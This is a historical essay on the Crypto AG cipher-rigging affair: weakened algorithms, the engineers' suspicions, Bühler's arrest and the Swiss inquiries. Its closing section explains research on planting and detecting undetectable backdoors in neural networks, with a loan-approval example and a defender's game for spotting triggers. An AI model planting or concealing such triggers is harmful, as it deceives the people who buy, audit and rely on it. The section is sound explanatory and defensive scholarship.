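Peter Frutiger, who ran research and development until 1977, fixed weak ciphers. Several Crypto AG patents name him as an inventor, so he could do the work himself, and as head of the department he did not have to persuade anyone. He improved the MCC-314 and travelled several times to Damascus to deal with the Syrian complaints that led him to repair the CSE-280 without authorization.

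After the NSA complained about the loss of the Syrian traffic, Wagner dismissed Frutiger on 10 March 1977. According to the CIA history, as the Daily Herald quotes it, Frutiger "had figured out the Minerva secret and it was not safe with him". The CIA was furious with Wagner because it had wanted Frutiger to stay on the payroll and keep quiet. The NSA also thought a resentful former employee was very dangerous, and it tried without success to find him another job without his knowledge.

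Their fears were justified, since Frutiger later talked to journalists and to Hans Bühler, the salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992. But keeping him would have been awkward too. He repaired the machines whenever a customer complained, as a head of research at an honest company should, and Wagner could hardly order him to stop without saying why.

### How management kept control

Control usually took the form of ordinary management decisions. An engineer would finish an algorithm, and a manager would announce that one from an outside party would replace it. According to Crypto Museum, the engineers could in most cases tell that the outside algorithm was weaker than their own. Executives often let them believe that it came from Siemens under its advisory contract. This explained where the designs came from, but not why they were so poor or why the company kept stopping its engineers from improving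 them.

The consultants from Intercom Associates also came in person to press for particular algorithms. If a strong design still got through, the owners could change the chip, as they did with most of the HC-740s. They needed only a manager willing to approve the new part, and the workers who fitted it didn't have to know what it did.

The company paid its staff well and kept a small sailboat on Lake Zug for them, but Caflisch noticed that "not all questions appeared to be welcome".

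At some point Wagner told a select group in the research department that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". The engineers took this to mean that the German government was restricting the company's technology, and they quietened down. The remark was clever because it was true, and it also fitted everything they had seen. A government that restricts exports might insist on weaker ciphers, send its own designs and forbid repairs. The developers of TEA1 later gave much the same explanation for the short key in their police-radio cipher. An export rule would also explain the separate readable and unreadable versions of the HC-570 that Crypto Museum describes. The engineers could therefore accept that the ciphers were deliberately weak without concluding that the people reading the messages owned the company.

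But a hint from the chief executive could not settle every technical argument, and after Frutiger left, the owners wanted a head of research who knew the secret. The CIA and the BND kept rejecting each other's candidates. Two men held the post briefly in 1978 before the agencies settled on Mickie Grützmann, an engineer from Siemens. His widow later told a Swiss documentary crew about a trip to the United States, and the podcast Malicious Life retells her story. She drove her husband to a wide gate on a road through a forest or park, and he could not tell her what he was going to do there. She now guesses that the CIA was preparing him for his work at the company.

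Grützmann was a capable engineer, but he could not bear the secrecy. Faced with angry customers and suspicious colleagues, he began to drink, and the company dismissed him after a traffic accident. His successor, another Siemens man, was better organized but answered questions no better. Both had the almost impossible job of giving technical reasons for bad technical decisions to people who could check those reasons.

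### Widman as the company's authority

In 1979 Kjell-Ove Widman travelled to Munich for what he thought were job interviews with executives from Crypto AG and Siemens. About half a dozen men questioned him in a hotel conference room. When the others broke for lunch, Jelto Burmeister of the BND and Richard Schroeder of the CIA stayed behind. Burmeister asked Widman whether he now understood who really owned Crypto AG. Widman later told agency historians that his world fell apart at that moment, but he agreed to work with them before leaving the room.

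The owners made him an independent adviser reporting directly to Wagner, rather than head of research, which gave him authority over the algorithms without a department to run. One of his first tasks was to rework the unreadable ciphers his colleagues had designed before he arrived, so that the agencies could read them. According to Crypto Museum, the hardest part of his job was explaining to those colleagues why this was necessary.

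An engineer who objected to an algorithm now had to argue with Widman, a professor of mathematics. The CIA history credits him with "a technical prominence that no one in CAG [Crypto AG] could challenge". A good mathematician can also find real faults in almost any design, so some of his objections to his colleagues' ciphers may have been sound, while the version he gave them back contained a new weakness. The engineers could have tested that version as they had tested the HC-500, but the partners had chosen Widman to make weaknesses that were harder to find.

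Widman stayed until January 1995. Most of the executives who knew the secret took only their Crypto AG salaries, but Widman also received covert pay, which the CIA raised substantially as his retirement approached. The CIA also gave him a medal.

### The Motorola minutes

The best document supporting the engineers' suspicions is the record of the Motorola meeting of 19 and 20 August 1975, which names Nora Mackebee of the NSA and Herb Frank of the CIA. The agencies had invented a consulting firm, but the Daily Herald points out that their people introduced themselves by their real names, which a Crypto AG employee wrote down.

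The Baltimore Sun reporters Scott Shane and Tom Bowman published part of the minutes on 10 December 1995, in a series on the NSA. According to Crypto Museum, they presented the minutes as conclusive evidence.

*Wer ist der befugte Vierte?* (Der Spiegel, 1996) cites a witness who had never worked for Crypto AG. Bob Newman, a Motorola engineer, knew Mackebee well from the 1970s, when she was introduced to him as a "consultant". He recalled that the consultants knew their way around Zug and gave Motorola staff travel tips for their visits to the factory. According to the magazine, the participants in the August 1975 meeting had come to see the prototype of a new cipher machine. This was probably the future HC-570, since Motorola delivered the first prototypes a month later. If so, an NSA cryptologist helped with the machine that Spörndli broke less than four years later.

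The Sun also interviewed several former Crypto AG engineers, whom it did not name. Wayner (1995), in *Balto Sun Followup*, summarized the newspaper's second article for a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts on 15 December, the day it appeared. The engineers said their boss had forced them to change designs according to technical documents that "mysterious visitors" had brought to the plant. Their account is more specific than a general suspicion of the NSA, and it matches what the CIA and BND histories later revealed about how algorithms reached the factory.

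Crypto AG responded with a two-page statement, calling the allegations "pure invention" and "old hearsay" that repeated tales at least 25 years old, and hinting that they were a ploy to harass the company. Their age didn't make them false, and the CIA and the BND had bought the firm in 1970, 25 years before the 1995 statement. Michael Grupe, the chief executive, blamed disgruntled employees. He had denied similar charges on Swiss television the year before, and according to the Daily Herald, he knew they were true.

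### How far to believe the engineers

People outside the company had little evidence beyond the engineers' word. In January 2008, long after the articles in the Sun and Der Spiegel, Schneier (2008) still wrote in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, "We don't know the truth here", although he thought a recent article on the affair set out the evidence well. Some of his readers were more sceptical. One called the evidence circumstantial, partly because it came from disgruntled former employees, and wondered why no academic had taken a machine apart. Another replied that this would cost money, and that a weak cipher would not prove the NSA was behind it. A third suggested that the NSA might benefit from the rumours, because they could drive customers away from a good foreign product.

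The last idea was wrong about Crypto AG but sensible in general, since the company's owners had damaged Gretag's reputation. A former employee's accusation could be a warning or part of a smear.

The press reports probably also relied on fewer witnesses than they seemed to. Der Spiegel's main source inside the company was a former employee under the pseudonym Ernst Polzer, who Crypto Museum believes was Frutiger. Frutiger had also appeared in disguise in a Swiss television report in 1994, and he may have been one of the Sun's unnamed engineers. Someone who followed all three reports might have mistaken one man's repeated account for confirmation by several people.

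Yet Polzer's account has held up well. He said he had to clear his developments with the "people from Bad Godesberg", meaning the German cipher authority based there. He said that some customers received a weaker cipher because the company thought it good enough for them. In more delicate cases, he said, the machine added information to the encrypted text that let anyone who knew about it reconstruct the key. The CSE-280, the machine Frutiger had repaired for Syria, did reveal its key in much this way, although one of Schneier's readers found the method improbable because a customer would notice the extra characters. If Frutiger was Polzer, he was describing a trick he had found himself, though he may have made it sound more common than it was.

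What Frutiger knew while he worked there is less clear. The agencies' histories describe him as a disloyal employee who uncovered the secret and lost his job. In February 2020, a few days after the story broke, he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that he had been fully aware of the secret, had actively worked with the CIA and the NSA, and had quit because he no longer wanted to help rig the machines. He had declined to speak to the Post.

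The agencies' account of Frutiger's departure is more believable than his. Their anger at Wagner for dismissing him would make no sense if he had resigned, and they had no obvious reason to invent a quarrel that made their own operation look badly run. Frutiger's account of what he knew has some support. Crypto Museum thinks the Motorola minutes back up the claim that he, Sture Nyberg and Oskar Stürzinger, the three Crypto AG men concerned, knew about the CIA and the NSA. But Newman also dealt with Mackebee, an NSA officer, and she had been presented to him as a consultant, so being in meetings with her did not mean knowing who she was.

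Frutiger's repairs are also hard to reconcile with active cooperation, unless he cooperated on some machines and secretly fixed others. He may have known early on that intelligence services supplied the algorithms and worked out only later that they owned the company. Both accounts would then be partly true, but he would be a poor example of an inspector who found a planted weakness by examining a product, because somebody had told him where the designs came from.

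Spörndli and Caflisch are better examples. Both spoke under their own names, and Caflisch left the company in 1995 partly because she had doubts and wanted to spend more time with her children. Their memories are not perfect evidence either. They spoke to the Post in January 2020, about forty years after the events, and the reporters had already read the CIA history and may have prompted them. Both had also stayed at the company for more than 15 years, which gave them some reason to stress how early they had been suspicious. Spörndli admitted that he had sometimes told himself it might be good for the Americans to know what dictators were doing, which he now calls "a cheap self-excuse".

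The agencies' own histories do, however, support the engineers on the discovery itself. They record that an employee who was not in on the secret broke the NSA's HC-500 algorithm long before it was due for replacement. The CIA's historian may have enjoyed telling this story because the failure makes Widman's later rescue look more impressive. But an intelligence service has little reason to invent a story in which a company engineer defeats its best work with a sentence of known text.

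## Hans Bühler's arrest and the official investigations

Unlike the engineers in Zug, Crypto AG's salesmen could not test the ciphers they sold, and some of the governments they visited trusted the ciphers less than they did. Hans Bühler, one of the best salesmen, had worked for the company for 13 years and was on his 25th trip to Iran when the Iranians arrested him in March 1992. He knew nothing about the CIA, the BND or weak algorithms, but his arrest led to the worst publicity the company had before its owners' secret came out, and to an inquiry in which Swiss police found almost nothing.

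### What Iran had reason to suspect

Iran had remained a loyal customer after the 1979 revolution, despite recurring rumours that the Americans could read the machines. In April 1986 it got stronger evidence that they could. A bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed two of them and a Turkish woman. Ten days later President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya. He told the nation that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the bombing a week beforehand and had reported its success to Tripoli the day after.

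Anyone who listened closely could work out that the Americans were reading Libyan messages. According to the Daily Herald, Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto AG machines, and Iranian officials questioned Bühler extensively that year. They then allowed him to keep travelling to Tehran for another six years.

This is understandable, because Reagan had revealed that somebody had read one country's messages, but not how. A weak cipher could explain it, but so could a bribed clerk or a stolen list of keys. Even if the cipher was weak, the Iranians could not tell whether their own machines had the same fault.

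### Nine months in Tehran

Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, which draws on the agencies' records, gives the fullest account of the case. Bühler flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992 with a return ticket for 20 March. Der Spiegel dates the arrest to 18 March. On 31 March the Swiss embassy told the company that the Iranians were holding him, the owner of Hasliran (Crypto AG's Iranian distributor), the owner's brother-in-law and an Iranian military officer. The grounds were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol.

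Swiss consular officials first saw Bühler on 20 April and found him in a bad mental state. The CIA had no idea how much he knew and worried about what he might say.

Bühler later said he was questioned for about five hours a day. He said his interrogators never beat him, but they strapped him to wooden benches and threatened to. They also told him that Crypto AG was a "spy center" working with foreign intelligence services. He apparently maintained throughout that he knew nothing about this, which was true.

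On 8 September the Iranians set bail at $1 million. Once it was paid, Bühler could leave the country, but he would have to return for his trial. Crypto AG could not raise the money and tried to bargain. The BND was willing to find the money if the CIA paid half. CIA officials feared that this might be illegal but agreed on 6 October. They had to withdraw the next day because the White House refused. Paying ransom was against American policy, although Congress had never made it a crime. The BND therefore paid the whole sum and passed it to the company through the Bundesvermögensverwaltung, a German federal body it used to move money covertly.

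Iran formally charged Bühler on 5 November, and he landed in Zürich on 5 January 1993. His daughter told a Swiss newspaper, in an interview that IFC Review summarizes, that the family at first believed Crypto AG had paid for his release. She also said the Swiss foreign ministry had been little help and kept advising the family to hire a lawyer.

### Had Iran discovered the rigging?

Many accounts say or imply that Iran suspected Crypto AG's machines were rigged when it arrested Hans Bühler. CovertAction Magazine writes that Iran charged him with disclosing its encryption keys to Western intelligence. A short page by Crypto Museum says that the Iranians suspected a backdoor in the machines. But the museum's longer page, based on the intelligence agencies' records, says that the Iranians did not mention rigged equipment when they announced the arrest or later.

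Readers of the same CIA history also disagree about why Iran arrested Bühler. The Washington Post's reporters, in the text carried by the Daily Herald, write that Iran was "belatedly acting on its long-standing suspicions". Crypto Museum reports that the CIA concluded Bühler was probably a random target, whom Iran meant to exchange for an Iranian in Swiss custody.

The Iranian was Zeyal Sarhadi, whom the French suspected in the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister, near Paris in August 1991. *Swiss Arrest Embassy Worker in Bakhtiar Murder, Iran Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that Iran's foreign ministry demanded his immediate release and warned the Swiss not to hand him over to France. Less than three months after Sarhadi's arrest, Iran was holding Bühler, a Swiss resident.

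A hostage exchange would explain the timing of Bühler's arrest better than the length of his detention. Time reports that Switzerland extradited Sarhadi to France about five months after arresting him, which would be around May 1992. The Swiss could no longer return him after that, yet Iran held Bühler for roughly another seven months. An exchange also would not explain why Iran arrested three of its own people with Bühler. The charges of bribery and illegal contacts explain that more easily. Bühler told his interrogators everything about his Iranian contacts, and this led to another 15 arrests. It is quite possible that Iran took him as a hostage and that officials then found him useful for identifying disloyal colleagues.

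The exchange theory is also only the CIA's guess. It deserves some weight because the agency was reading most of Iran's encrypted messages, but nobody has shown that the guess was based on them.

Bühler's memory of the questioning suggests that the Iranians suspected the company. This does not contradict the charges, because interrogators can ask about things that prosecutors cannot prove. But suspicion does not show that they had found the flaw. If an Iranian codebreaker had broken the cipher, the interrogators could have asked specific questions about the machine, and Bühler seems to have faced only a general accusation about the firm. Iran is also not among the governments known to have complained about a weak algorithm. The best evidence that it had not found the flaw is that, after releasing him, it "resumed its purchase of CAG equipment almost immediately", according to the CIA history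 as quoted by the Daily Herald.

So Iran probably had a reasonable suspicion that it could neither confirm nor rule out. Bühler could not settle the question for his interrogators, because an unwitting salesman would sincerely deny the rigging whether or not it existed. The Iranians could learn nothing about the machines from nine months of such denials, which may even have reassured them.

### Bühler against Crypto AG

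At Zürich airport, a journalist suggested to Bühler that something was wrong with the company's equipment and slipped a card with a telephone number into his pocket, which Bühler did not notice at the time. He came home traumatized. He was convinced that the company had not fought hard enough for him, and he wondered whether the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did.

The records contradict his first complaint, and Crypto Museum finds that the company had done everything it could to free him. Bühler also said that Crypto AG wanted him to repay the million dollars. He later withdrew this, but CovertAction Magazine still repeats it as fact. He was right that something was wrong, though, and his dismissal made him look further. Michael Grupe, the chief executive, dismissed him on 10 March 1993 against the wishes of the BND and the CIA, who would have preferred to keep him close.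 A week later Bühler found the card and rang the number. Peter Frutiger, the former head of research, whom the company had dismissed 16 years earlier, answered.

Frutiger could tell Bühler things about the machines that Bühler had never known when he sold them. Bühler began contacting current and former employees, apparently almost all of them, and phoned Heinz Wagner, the former chief executive. In December 1993 he accepted 250,000 Swiss francs from the company and promised not to ask for more. The agreement did not forbid him to talk to the press. Early in 1994 he was saying that the company's real owner was not Siemens but the BND, acting through the Bundesvermögensverwaltung. He was right about the channel but named only one of the two intelligence services involved.

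On 23 March 1994 Swiss and Austrian television broadcast Bühler's story, to coincide with *Verschlüsselt*, a book about the case by the Swiss journalist Res Strehle. Grupe appeared in the programme and denied everything. His best argument was that the German and Swiss governments bought from Crypto AG and would never have done so if the Germans were rigging the equipment. But Crypto AG didn't sell every customer the same cipher, so those purchases didn't show that other customers' machines were secure. The CIA's historian thought Grupe's performance was credible and "may have saved the program". Strehle unintentionally helped Grupe by including a suggestion that Boris Hagelin's son Bo, who died in a car crash in 1970, had been murdered. There was no sign of foul play, so the suggestion gave readers a reason to doubt the rest of Strehle's account.

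The owners then had to decide whether to sue Bühler, which might reveal the truth at trial, or pay him off, which would look like an admission. In July 1994 the company obtained a court order that temporarily stopped him from repeating his charges, and in August the CIA decided to go ahead with a lawsuit and prolong it until he ran out of money or strength. A year later the court ruled that Bühler had to prove that the machines were rigged, and Crypto AG had to prove that Western intelligence had never manipulated them.

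No inspection could have proved the second claim even for an honest firm, and for Crypto AG it was false. But the trial never reached that question. In September 1995 the company learned that Bühler had given an interview to Scott Shane of the Baltimore Sun, in breach of the court order, and used this to press him into a second settlement. He declared that his accusations were groundless. The company paid up to 150,000 francs of his legal costs, and he would owe 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press again. He died in July 2018, about a year and a half before the Post and its partners showed that he had been right.

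His accusations did more damage to sales than the flaws customers had found themselves. At least half a dozen governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, among them Argentina, Italy, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. Argentina, Italy and Egypt had all discovered weak ciphers in earlier years and had stayed with the company after a repair. They may have been tired of the company by then, but an accusation about who owned it was also harder to answer than a complaint about a cipher, because the company could not fix the problem with new chips.

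### Why the BND gave up its share

For years the BND had disliked spying on Germany's European partners, whom it also wanted to protect from American espionage, and had resented the Americans' habit of treating allies as targets. After reunification, exposure would have harmed Germany more than the United States.

Money also mattered to the BND, which had a modest budget and had used its half of Crypto AG's profits to pay for other operations. In 1987 the company failed to make a profit for the first time, and the partners could see that they would soon have to put money in, which the CIA could afford to do. Crypto Museum lists the reasons the BND weighed in 1992: the differences between the two services, relations with Europe, rising costs, the growing risk of exposure, and the Bühler affair.

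The affair strengthened all the other reasons for the Germans to sell. It exposed the company to questions that the BND could not control, and it caused a quarrel about money. The Germans had hoped to recover half of the bail from the CIA, but never did. Half a million dollars is small compared with the roughly $17 million that the CIA eventually paid for the German shares, so that sum alone is very unlikely to have decided the matter. But the Germans had paid alone to protect a secret that belonged to both services, which made the partnership less attractive.

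In early 1993, soon after Bühler's return, the CIA began planning to buy the Germans out. That year Konrad Porzner, the head of the BND, told CIA director James Woolsey that the German government's support was weakening. The two services reached an agreement in September and in December signed a memorandum that immediately ended all contact between the BND and the company. The television broadcast came three months later, so the Germans left for fear of a scandal that had not yet happened. Some German intelligence officers regretted leaving and blamed the politicians.

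Kjell-Ove Widman had doubts about Crypto AG having a single owner. He thought the two owners had kept each other honest, and he wondered how one owner would decide which customers received machines whose messages it could read.

### What the Swiss police examined

After 1995, defenders of Crypto AG could say that the Swiss police had investigated and found no proof. Crypto Museum adds that the machines "were investigated as well", also without result. A reader could infer that police experts took machines apart in the 1990s and failed to find the planted weaknesses.

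After the revelations of February 2020, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation (GPDel), the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, obtained the surviving files and heard testimony from 32 current and former officials. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), gives a different account. It describes a technical examination in the early 1980s and an inquiry based on interviews in 1994. The museum's remark about the machines probably refers to the 1980s examination.

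The examination stemmed from a report by Frutiger. In 1977, after his dismissal, he went to the federal police through senior army officers he knew from his military service. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 the office proposed obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. Finding a country willing to help took so long that in March 1980 the head of the police decided against a formal investigation for the time being.

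In 1982 the signals office finally gained access to a suitable machine belonging to one of Switzerland's neighbours. A year later it concluded that the accusation of tampering was neither proven nor finally refuted. It could not rule out manipulation because it had found one discrepancy between the machine's logic circuits and the description in the user documentation.

Crypto Museum gives a more dramatic account. It says that the police examined "some" equipment and found that the algorithms were not what they should have been, and that Frutiger's charges were therefore clearly valid, although not provable in court. GPDel's more cautious account is better because GPDel had the Swiss files. GPDel also warns that the CIA history, though authentic, is often imprecise about Switzerland and sometimes demonstrably wrong.

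Examining one machine was a poor way to judge a company that sold different ciphers to different countries. A machine sold to West Germany would presumably have been secure. Austria and Italy had complained in the 1970s, so a machine from either country might already have been repaired. Even a flawless examination could have revealed nothing about the machines sold to Iran or Egypt.

Comparing the circuits with the documentation would not necessarily expose a planted weakness either. If somebody builds a badly wired shift register and draws it correctly in the manual, the machine matches its description. The comparison catches changes that somebody made after writing the manual or left out of it, but the NSA's designs were weak from the beginning. When the comparison does find a discrepancy, as it did here, the cause may be an outdated diagram or a careless technical writer, and the BND's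 rules for rigged algorithms relied on this kind of doubt.

The possible offence was illegal intelligence work, so the police also had to show that somebody had weakened a cipher for a foreign service, not just that it was weak. After 1983 the signals office concentrated on the security of machines in use in Switzerland and had nobody free to investigate whether that had happened.

### Twenty-one interviews

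The police questioned Bühler in January 1993, mainly about Iran's espionage charges, and then stopped investigating. In March 1994, with the broadcast approaching, they resumed, to find out whether foreign intelligence controlled the company and whether anyone had deliberately manipulated the machines. By November they had interviewed Bühler a second time, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and members of the Siemens advisory board.

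According to GPDel, only two of these people could describe manipulation first-hand, and the rest had heard rumours from others. Crypto Museum describes two witnesses who may be the same people. One, an engineer with 27 years at the company, said he had proof about the MCC-314 but that his confidentiality agreement prevented him from presenting it. The agencies' histories support what he said about the machine. The other said the German cipher authority had rigged the CRM-008 voice scrambler, and called this "cryptographic castration".

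Frutiger was potentially the best witness. He accurately told the police that the company's ties to Western intelligence had been an open secret when he was a student in the 1960s, and he named Nora Mackebee of the NSA. But he had no documents, and the police had no independent way to check what he said. He then grew frightened, denied that he was the disguised man in the television programme, said that his life was in danger, and changed his story until the police stopped believing him.

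The investigators did find some real clues. In May 1994 the head of the police wrote to GPDel that there were signs of two quality levels in the company's encryption, and that the firm was strikingly reluctant to say who owned it. Investigators could trace the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German capital. The justice ministry pressed Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help find the owners, without success. According to the CIA history, management had told Stucky the truth that same spring, but in 2020 he told GPDel that he had never known it.

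In their final report, dated 3 May 1995, the police stated that Crypto AG's true owners remained unknown. They had too little evidence to open a criminal investigation, but without one they presumably had few ways to make an engineer break his confidentiality agreement or a law firm open its files. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent the company a letter summarizing the inconclusive result. The company could use this letter to reassure nervous customers.

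### What Swiss intelligence already knew

While the police were looking for Crypto AG's owners, the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew who they were. This service, the Strategischer Nachrichtendienst (SND), was then part of the army. From the autumn of 1993 it had reliable information that the American and German intelligence services owned the company. It also knew that the company exported "weak" machines, which GPDel defines as machines whose encryption could be broken with a realistic effort.

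The SND learned this by gathering information about the company, its customers and the technical details of its ciphers, not by testing a machine. GPDel does not disclose how the SND got the information. Niklaus Oberholzer, a former federal judge, wrote a fuller account of about 90 pages that went only to GPDel and the government. The SND wanted the technical details so that it could break the weak ciphers itself, and it could also use them to look for similar weaknesses in equipment that Switzerland had bought. At first it collected them on its own. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it kept its access only because the Americans agreed. GPDel therefore treats the arrangement as cooperation between the two countries' services, for which Switzerland shares responsibility.

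When the police investigated, the SND told them it had no indication that foreign intelligence was behind Crypto AG. It did not inform the defence minister either. Only the head of the service and one or two others knew. GPDel concludes that the SND should have given its findings to the police, and that it had no authority to put its sources and relations with the Americans above a criminal inquiry.

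So the police's finding of "no evidence" in 1995 meant only that they had not obtained the evidence, which existed inside their own government. GPDel does not blame the police. It finds that they used every means then available and that no politician obstructed their work.

According to Crypto Museum's account of the CIA history, a Swiss official supposedly told the CIA that he could make sure any investigation would show "no manipulation of the gear". He also said that if the police turned to ETH, the technical university in Zürich, he could handle four of the five mathematicians who might do the work. He may have been boasting, and the CIA history is weak on Swiss matters. The CIA may also never have needed his help, since the 1994 inquiry seems to have relied on interviews. But the story is consistent with GPDel's finding that the intelligence service protected the secret, and it suggests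 that a country with few experts in a subject may not have any independent ones.

GPDel's account has limits. The Swiss services destroyed files for decades, some as late as 2011 to 2014, and GPDel cannot guarantee that the police records are complete. The SND's papers survived in a converted military bunker. GPDel had also played a small part in the affair it was judging. In 1994 the committee read the police chief's letter and apparently asked nothing more. In 2007 it was told in a fact sheet that many makers of cipher equipment built in weaknesses for certain customers and that American intelligence was behind the practice, but nobody told it that one of those makers was in Zug.

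### Omnisec

GPDel reports that every check confirmed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. But another Swiss manufacturer had supplied insecure equipment to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large companies. GPDel did not name the firm. According to Crypto Museum, Swiss television identified it on 25 November 2020 as Omnisec, which had taken over Gretag's bank encryption business.

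According to Swissinfo, the devices belonged to Omnisec's OC-500 series, and UBS, the country's largest bank, was among the buyers. Ueli Maurer, a cryptologist who advised the firm, told Swiss television that the NSA had approached Omnisec through him in 1989. His account is evidence of the agency's interest, but it doesn't show what the firm agreed to. GPDel calls the devices insecure, while Swissinfo goes further and calls them manipulated.

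Swiss ministries and spies used insecure equipment for years, and officials noticed only in the mid-2000s. By then the SND had known for about ten years that a Swiss cipher company was selling weakened machines on behalf of foreign intelligence, and had been studying how the weak ciphers worked. Switzerland also had capable cryptologists and a nearby supplier. Few of Crypto AG's customers had any of these advantages. Grupe had argued on television that the Swiss government would never buy a rigged machine, but it did buy one if Swissinfo is right about the OC-500.

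Once the defence ministry knew of the weaknesses, it had them fixed. GPDel writes that the Swiss found such flaws in several types of equipment and corrected them themselves, with substantial help from the intelligence service's information. It concludes that the government can be sure of secure encryption only from suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland and are demonstrably in Swiss hands. That advice seems insufficient, because a buyer would have taken Omnisec for such a supplier. GPDel's other condition, that the government have its own people who can break ciphers, seems more important, because checking a machine for weaknesses takes the same skill as exploiting them.

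## What theory says about detecting flaws planted in AI models

GPDel advised the Swiss government to keep its own codebreakers, assuming that skilled people with a machine's full design can judge the machine. An AI model is harder to judge, because even the people who trained it cannot say what most of its parts do. Theorists have therefore asked whether any method could find a flaw planted in a model. Their answers depend on how the flaw got in and what the inspector can see.

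### Every number on view

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, represented as numbers, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A medium-sized language model has seven to nine billion weights. A training program sets them by starting with random values and adjusting them slightly after each batch of examples, so that the outputs move closer to the ones the developers want.

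Someone with a complete copy of a model can read every weight and repeat every calculation, and still not know why it gives a particular answer. Each wire in an H-460 had a job that its designer could have explained, but in a trained network one behaviour usually depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. No specification gives the correct value of each weight, so an inspector cannot look for one that is wrong.

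Comparing the model with a sound one helps less than it did with the Philips chips. A programmer can reorder the units in a layer, moving their weights along with them, without changing the model's answers, and for a layer of 1,000 units the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. Two training runs without tampering also end with different weights if they start from different random values. A byte-by-byte comparison is therefore useful only if the inspector has the exact model as it was before the saboteur altered it. Researchers were still trying to work out what the parts of trained networks do when Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) discussed the problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

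### Rare triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally except on certain inputs, called triggers, chosen by whoever planted the flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly builds the model so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell approvals to applicants the bank would have turned down.

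The bank will probably test the model on old applications whose outcomes it knows. If the backdoor affects a fraction p of inputs, a random test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of random tests | Chance that all miss if 1 input in 1,000 is affected | Chance that all miss if 1 in a billion is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9999% |
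| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.999% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 37% |

For the rarer trigger, the bank would need about three billion tests to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it once. At a hundred tests a second, that takes almost a year. An attacker can easily make the trigger rarer still by using a secret string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a random one would almost never match. The rarity doesn't hinder the attacker, who knows the trigger and can use it at will.

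A tester who hits a trigger may also fail to notice it. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a backdoor affects one input in 1,000, 10,000 tests will turn up about 1,000 ordinary mistakes and ten planted ones. The bank would have to guess that those ten had a different cause. A good score on such tests is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor, just as an even balance of ones and zeros is little evidence that a keystream is unpredictable.

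### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some settings an inspector has no better way to search for a backdoor than testing at random. Their 2022 definition calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the rigged model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than a coin toss. This covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas the BND's rule mentioned only the usual statistical tests. "Efficient" excludes methods like trying every possible key, whose running time grows exponentially with the key's length.

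"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a flaw can be hidden in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the inspection is black-box, meaning the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Even an inspector who can query both the original and the rigged version cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption online banking also relies on.

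A white-box inspector also has the weights and, in these proofs, even the training data. The white-box proofs cover only particular training methods for simple networks. They also need stronger assumptions, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet certain constraints, and shows that even unlimited computing power would give an inspector of those networks little help.

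These backdoors avoid the conflict between keeping a weakness exclusive to the saboteur and making it look innocent. The saboteur, who trains the model, holds a secret key, and in the black-box version, people who have seen some triggers still cannot make new ones without it. An inspector cannot tell that the key exists, so the saboteur needs no innocent explanation for the weakness unless the key leaks.

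The white-box proofs suggest one precaution. In them, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the method requires. A buyer could supply those numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This precaution also helps only a buyer who knows how to train the model and is just renting computers. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise cannot prescribe the method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case for future work.

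### When an inspector can recognize a trigger

Christiano and colleagues give the inspector an easier task. They do not ask whether a model contains a backdoor, but whether a particular input is a trigger, which a monitoring program could check whenever someone used the model. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
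3. The attacker makes a rigged model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on almost everything else.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the rigged model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole model but has no honest copy to compare it with. The attacker must not know the trigger when picking the honest model, or the game can become hopeless for the defender. For example, in a family of models that each output "yes" for exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger could pick the honest model that outputs "yes" for it, then rig that model by moving the "yes" to another input. Whether given the honest model or the rigged one, the defender would almost always see a model with one "yes" and an input that gets a "no", and could only guess which model it was.

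If the trigger is random and computing time is unlimited, the defender can often win. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a sample of ordinary inputs, trains a fresh model on them, and runs the fresh model on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the fresh models give a different answer from the suspect model, the input is probably a trigger.

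The same rarity that made the bank's tests fail now helps the defender. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and each sample contains 200,000 inputs, the formula above implies that about 82 per cent of the samples contain no altered answers. Fresh models trained on those samples learn only from unaltered answers.

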